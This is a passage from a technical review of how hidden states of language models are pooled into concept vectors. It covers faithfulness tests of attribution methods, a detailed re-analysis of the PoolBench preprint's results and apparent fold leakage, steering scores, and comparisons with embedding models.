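With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method did worse than chance. Fourteen of those used gradients, which often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest. Only the comparison with the random sets revealed this failure. Basu and Chakraborty averaged attention over all layers and heads, so attention from selected heads might do better. In three models, they found no detectable correlation between the win rate and overlap with human marks, but with about 400 examples per model they could not rule out a weak one.

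Masking isn't necessarily safer than deletion. In GPT-2, replacing the other tokens with an unknown-word marker reduced attention's win rate on short film reviews from 59.8% to 12.9%. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats a masking test as valid only if the model saw masked contexts during training. Some tests of current models, including those in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), replace token embeddings with zeros, which raises the same concern.

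*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a gentler test that keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score. A method with higher scores keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same share of tokens on average. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.25, and their square roots (α = 0.5) average 0.40. Pooling weights need this adjustment because they sum to 1 and would otherwise keep only one token per passage on average, however long the passage is.

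Another approach is to replace the important tokens with plausible text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a language model to write the replacements, and the resulting text consistently resembled the training data. The ranking of attribution methods stayed the same with different rewriting models but changed considerably with deletion or masking. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) similarly prefers swapping tokens to adding random noise, because noise may make the task unintelligible to the model.

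Pooling weights apply to hidden states rather than words, but edited pairs allow a similar test. Suppose two passages differ only in their hedging words and align token by token. We can run the model on the hedged version, replace its top-weighted states at the pooled layer with those from the unhedged version, and ask whether the writer sounds certain. As a control, we can replace the same number of states at random positions. Each state is one the model produces for ordinary text, although the model may not have encountered such a mixture of states from two passages.

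## Weighted pooling compared with uniform averaging

Weighted pooling can emphasize the right tokens and still produce a vector no better than a plain average. The most direct comparison is PoolBench, in which Agarwal tested attention-weighted pooling and uniform averaging on the same passages. It is a single-author preprint, and some of its results contradict its own definitions, so the scores need checking before anyone relies on them.

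### The PoolBench results

The benchmark has 37,693 passages and covers 17 concepts. Most concepts have about 700 positive and 700 negative training passages. For seven concepts (hedging, causation, contrast, conditionality, negation, legal formality and frustration), the negative passages are copies of the positive ones with the concept's words removed or replaced. For the other ten, which include academic tone, toxicity, deference and sentiment in film reviews, the positive and negative passages are separate texts.

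For each concept and pooling rule, Agarwal pools every passage at one layer, trains a linear classifier on four fifths of the passages and scores the remaining fifth. This is repeated five times with a different fifth held out, so every passage is scored by a classifier that was not trained on it. The table shows the AUROC for 13 of the 19 rules, averaged over concepts. The average rank is the mean of a rule's ranks among all 19 rules, from 1 (best) to 19, across combinations of concept and model.

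| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Average | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four chunk averages | 0.7802 | 0.7836 | 0.7758 | 0.7799 | 4.70 |
| Selected attention heads | 0.7772 | 0.7650 | 0.7760 | 0.7727 | 6.76 |
| Attention-weighted | 0.7747 | 0.7650 | 0.7710 | 0.7702 | 7.82 |
| Uniform average | 0.7673 | 0.7751 | 0.7676 | 0.7700 | 6.97 |
| Uniform, states scaled to length 1 | 0.7675 | 0.7733 | 0.7669 | 0.7692 | 7.97 |
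| Uniform, content words only | 0.7661 | 0.7731 | 0.7660 | 0.7684 | 6.85 |
| Average of last 16 tokens | 0.7688 | 0.7752 | 0.7538 | 0.7659 | 12.30 |
| One random token | 0.7661 | 0.7718 | 0.7568 | 0.7649 | 7.88 |
| Last token | 0.7768 | 0.7642 | 0.7509 | 0.7640 | 13.12 |
| Maximum of each dimension | 0.7506 | 0.7527 | 0.7393 | 0.7475 | 11.64 |
| First token, listed as "CLS" | 0.6624 | 0.6669 | 0.6605 | 0.6633 | 13.33 |
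| More weight on rare words | 0.5921 | 0.6118 | 0.6132 | 0.6057 | 16.45 |
| First token | 0.5003 | 0.4981 | 0.5071 | 0.5018 | 13.00 |

Averaged over the three models, attention-weighted pooling scores 0.0002 higher than uniform averaging. It leads by 0.0074 on Llama and 0.0034 on Mistral but trails by 0.0101 on Gemma, and its average rank is slightly worse. Agarwal treats differences above about 0.015 between such averages as reliable. No gap between attention-weighted pooling and uniform averaging is that large, and neither is the winning rule's 0.0099 lead over uniform averaging. The preprint's main finding is the winning rule's lead over the last token, which is 0.0159, just above the threshold.

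Agarwal also reports that 77 pairs of rules differ significantly in rank, with a critical distance of 8.069 between average ranks. Only 15 pairs differ by that much in the published ranks, although the test and the ranks may cover different sets of concepts. The ranks of attention and uniform averaging differ by 0.85, far too little to be significant.

### Scores below chance

The checks in this and the next two subsections are arithmetic on the published tables and definitions. Agarwal does not report them.

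On Llama and Gemma, uniform averaging scores below 0.5 on six of the seven concepts with edited pairs, and on none of the other ten. Agarwal describes such scores as near chance and concludes that the models' hidden states do not represent these concepts in a usable form. But with 700 passages in each class, an uninformative classifier would score 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.015, so a typical score of 0.42 is five standard errors below chance. A weak signal would give scores close to 0.5, so something else must be lowering them.

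The likely cause is that the folds separated the pairs. The preprint does not mention keeping pairs together, and with five random folds, a test passage's partner is in the training set about 80% of the time. If a positive passage about fishing quotas is in the test fold, for example, its edited copy may be among the negative training passages. The two have almost the same hidden states, so the classifier has learned to associate this subject with the negative label and gives the positive passage a low score. The opposite happens to a negative passage whose positive version is in the training set.

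It is also unclear which classifier produced the leaderboard scores. Agarwal describes it as logistic regression, but the scores average 0.7373 over all rules, and a separate comparison gives exactly that figure for DiffMean and 0.7313 for logistic regression. Splitting the pairs would lower the scores with either method, because DiffMean subtracts the average of the negative training passages, so its direction points away from their subject matter.

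The next table separates the six affected concepts from the other eleven, using the results for each concept on Llama and Gemma.

| Rule | Llama, 11 concepts | Llama, 6 affected | Gemma, 11 concepts | Gemma, 6 affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | 0.956 | 0.42 | 0.963 | 0.43 |
| Attention-weighted | 0.952 | 0.45 | 0.947 | 0.43 |
| Average of four chunk averages | 0.959 | 0.45 | 0.963 | 0.45 |
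| Last token | 0.950 | 0.46 | 0.943 | 0.44 |
| First token | 0.499 | 0.50 | 0.499 | 0.50 |

The first token contains no information about the passage, yet it scores highest of the five on the six affected concepts. This also explains why its average rank is slightly better than the last token's. On these concepts, a higher AUROC may only mean that a rule makes the two versions of a passage less alike, which is no reason to prefer that rule.

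Attention's lead over uniform averaging on Llama comes entirely from these six concepts. On causation, for example, attention scores 0.453 and uniform averaging scores 0.408. Attention never beats uniform averaging on the other eleven concepts on Llama. The same six concepts account for about nine tenths of the winning rule's lead over uniform averaging on Llama, and for nearly all of it on Gemma.

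PoolBench therefore can't show whether attention helps with hedging, causation or contrast. According to the separation formula, good weights should help most with these sparse concepts. Testing them would require keeping both versions of each passage in the same fold.

### Rules that do not match their definitions

The winning rule divides a passage into four chunks, averages the tokens in each chunk and then averages the four results. This is the same as uniform averaging if the number of tokens is divisible by four. A passage of 401 tokens, however, has three chunks of 101 tokens and one of 98, so each token in the first three chunks gets a weight of 1/(4 × 101) = 1/404 and each token in the last gets 1/(4 × 98) = 1/392, compared with 1/401 for uniform averaging.

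The last chunk's total weight rises from 24.4% to 25%, so the pooled vector moves by only 0.6% of the difference between the last chunk's average and the average of the other three. Such a small change is unlikely to explain the results on conditionality, where the rule raises AUROC from 0.416 to 0.492 on Llama, from 0.421 to 0.534 on Gemma and from 0.406 to 0.527 on Mistral.

The two rules can differ much more on short texts. A 17-token comment has chunks of 5, 5, 5 and 2 tokens, so its last two tokens get about twice their uniform weight. Only deference and toxicity include passages this short, yet on Llama and Gemma the winning rule beats uniform averaging there by less than 0.005, and sometimes does worse. The large gains appear on longer texts, where the two rules are almost the same by definition.

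One possible explanation is that the software gives the end of the passage more weight than the definition does. The average of the last four tokens scores 0.75 to 0.81 on conditionality in the three models, so extra weight there would help. Whatever the cause, the results are not evidence that averaging in chunks is better than averaging all tokens at once.

Other rules have similar problems:

- **First token.** Agarwal defines two rules as the state of the first token, but they score 0.50 and 0.66. On planning, one scores 0.5 and the other a perfect 1.0 on both Llama and Gemma. If the second rule actually uses the first word after the BOS token, that word alone separates the positive passages from the negative ones, and planning is a poor test of pooling.
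- **Random token.** On film reviews, the random token scores 0.921 on Gemma, almost the same as uniform averaging (0.922) and higher than the last token (0.905). A random token is often in the first half of the review, where its state cannot depend on anything in the second half. The rule does clearly worse than uniform averaging on toxicity and deference, which have shorter passages. An average over a random sample of many tokens would produce this pattern, because such a sample resembles the full average more closely in a long text.
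- **Selected heads.** This rule is meant to use the ten attention heads that best predict each concept. On Gemma, its scores are identical to those of attention-weighted pooling for every concept. At least one of the two rules was probably not run as described, so attention's results on Gemma are less certain than those on Llama.

The rule for weighting rare words gives each token a weight of 0.001/(0.001 + p), where p is the word's frequency, and then removes the direction along which the pooled vectors vary most. Agarwal concludes from its poor result that giving common words less weight is harmful. The result probably has a different explanation, because averaging only the content words also leaves out most common words and does about as well as uniform averaging.

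Removing the main direction of variation is a more likely cause. When the positives are scientific abstracts and the negatives are Reddit posts, the main direction of variation is probably the difference between the classes. On Llama, the rule scores 0.515 on academic tone, compared with 0.9998 for uniform averaging. For toxicity, both classes come from the same sources, and the rule scores 0.934 on Gemma, the highest of all 19.

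### The concepts that still allow a comparison

Uniform averaging scores above 0.97 in both models on seven of the eleven concepts without below-chance scores, so those seven are too easy to help distinguish good pooling from bad. The other four are shown below.

| Concept | Llama, uniform | Llama, attention | Gemma, uniform | Gemma, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 0.8886 | 0.8881 | 0.8990 | 0.8999 |
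| Frustration | 0.8736 | 0.8597 | 0.8768 | 0.8456 |
| Film-review sentiment | 0.8782 | 0.8557 | 0.9215 | 0.8631 |
| Toxicity | 0.9047 | 0.8912 | 0.9228 | 0.8379 |
| Average | 0.8863 | 0.8737 | 0.9050 | 0.8616 |

Attention-weighted pooling scores lower than uniform averaging on the four concepts, by an average of 0.013 for Llama and 0.043 for Gemma. Four concepts are too few for a general ranking, but the results no longer look like a tie. Frustration is the only one of the four that depends on particular marker words, and attention weighting does worse there too. The frustration passages are also edited pairs, so splitting the pairs may have affected those scores, even though they are well above 0.5.

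The result applies only to the simplest form of attention weighting, which uses all heads in one layer and, as defined, doesn't correct for position or attention sinks. Either effect could lower the scores. A version that drops the first token, corrects for position and selects heads on separate data could do better, but PoolBench doesn't include one.

On Llama, the last token scores 0.934 on film-review sentiment, ahead of the winning rule (0.898) and uniform averaging (0.878). This contradicts Agarwal's claim that the winning rule beats the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 on every concept of medium difficulty in every model. Uniform averaging does better than the last token on toxicity, at 0.905 against 0.834. A film review often ends with a verdict, but the last word of a toxic comment may not be the insulting one.

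### Steering and the gradient reference

PoolBench also tests how well each rule's concept vector steers the model. A trained classifier counts tokens that express the concept, and the score is

(count with steering − count without steering) / total number of output tokens.

A score of 0.05 means five extra concept tokens per hundred. Agarwal reports that the score for attention-weighted pooling is close to zero on Llama and Gemma, and recommends uniform averaging for those who mainly want to steer.

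Uniform averaging's advantage is very small, however. Gemma's published scores over the 17 concepts average −0.002 for uniform averaging and −0.007 for attention weighting. Neither method increased the concepts overall, and the difference between them is about the size that Agarwal considers hard to distinguish from random variation in the generated text. On academic tone, steering with the uniform average lowered the score by 0.067. The attention sink may still distort a steering vector, but these results are weak evidence that it does, because uniform averaging fails as well.

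Agarwal reports saliency-weighted pooling only as a reference, weighting tokens by input times gradient at the selected layer. This weighting outperformed the best ordinary pooling rule by the widest margins on deference, toxicity and frustration. Agarwal interprets these gaps as room for better pooling.

That conclusion depends on which output the method differentiates, but the preprint's description doesn't specify this. If the output is the score for the correct class, the weights leak the label, which could explain the gaps. If it is the same concept score for every passage, or the probability of the next word, the gaps could be real.

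Agarwal also calls the input-times-gradient result an upper bound, but the method doesn't guarantee the best possible weights, and ordinary rules can match or exceed it on easy concepts. On the marker-based concepts, it scores about 0.40 to 0.45, like the other rules. Agarwal takes these scores as further evidence that the hidden states don't contain those concepts, but the same folds would also explain them.

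### Generated text and short sentences

Two other studies compare uniform averaging with simpler alternatives, though neither tests attention or saliency weights. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, a 2026 conference paper, examines ways to summarise a model's hidden states during generation. It compares the pooled states with reference embeddings in vision-language, reasoning and protein-language tasks. The uniform average over the generated tokens aligned better with the reference than any single token's state.

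Averaging can help by cancelling noise, but the paper argues that this does not explain the whole improvement. Mixing states from different segments of an answer, different random runs or different descriptions of the content also improved the alignment. This suggests that different tokens hold different parts of the meaning. A rule that puts nearly all its weight on one token would lose some of that meaning.

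Averaging did not bring the same benefit for prompt tokens, which the paper connects to causal masking. Researchers usually compute concept vectors from passages the model reads, not from text it writes, so a good result for averaging generated tokens doesn't establish how to pool a passage such as a film review. The paper also measures how well a vector matches a reference embedding, and a vector can match well but still separate a particular concept poorly.

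The best pooling rule for short financial texts varied by topic. Hazenoot and colleagues trained probes on four language models, using 2,000 labelled sentences for each of three topics. They pooled each layer's token representations by taking the last token, the uniform average or the maximum of each dimension, then combined the predictions from nearly all layers. The table shows the most accurate probe for each topic. The last column is for a logistic regression on the output of Qwen-3-Embedding-8B, a model trained to turn text into vectors.

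| Topic | Best pooling rule | Model | Accuracy | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Last token | Qwen-3-8B | 0.951 | 0.943 |
| Social | Maximum of each dimension | Qwen-3-8B | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Governance | Maximum of each dimension | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.864 | 0.836 |

Uniform averaging did not come first on any topic, but these results don't show that it is a poor choice. Each winner is the best of twelve combinations of model and pooling rule, so chance may have affected which came first. The best probes for the four models differ by less than 0.01 on each topic, while the 95% confidence intervals extend 0.010 to 0.016 on either side.

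The task may also favour the last token. Hazenoot and colleagues wrapped each sentence in a fixed statement that directed the model towards the topic. A token after the sentence can then encode information about whether the sentence fits that topic, whereas the last token of an ordinary passage mainly helps predict what comes next.

Taking the maximum of each dimension worked best on two of these topics but did worse than uniform averaging on all three models in PoolBench. Text length could be one reason, since a maximum over 400 tokens has many more chances to pick up an extreme value unrelated to the concept than a maximum over a single sentence. A pooling rule chosen on sentences may therefore fail on longer passages.

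### Text-embedding models

Developers of embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for search, clustering or classification, have also compared pooling rules. The main difference from concept vectors is that training usually changes the language model along with the pooling layer. The model can therefore learn to put useful information wherever the pooling rule collects it, just as the recurrent networks in the 2019 studies could adapt to uniform weights.

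*NV-Embed* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attention-based pooling layer and reported better results than with a plain average or the last token. Each token's state attends to a set of trained vectors, which produces a new state for that token. The layer then averages the new states uniformly instead of weighting tokens by the attention they receive. Its improvement comes from transforming the states before pooling, so it is not evidence for unequal token weights.

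Tang and Yang (2024), in *Pooling and Attention*, trained several embedding models from the same language model and data that differed only in their pooling rule and attention mask. No design was best for every task. A trained pooling layer with bidirectional attention did better than last-token pooling with causal attention on text similarity and search, but it was not significantly better on classification and clustering.

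In the financial study, the best probe beat the general embedding model on two topics and was slightly behind it on the third. A probe on a frozen language model can thus do about as well as a model trained to produce text vectors, although the probe also had the advantage of combining many layers. None of these comparisons applies a frozen model's own attention weights to unchanged hidden states, so they don't show whether those weights would beat a uniform average.
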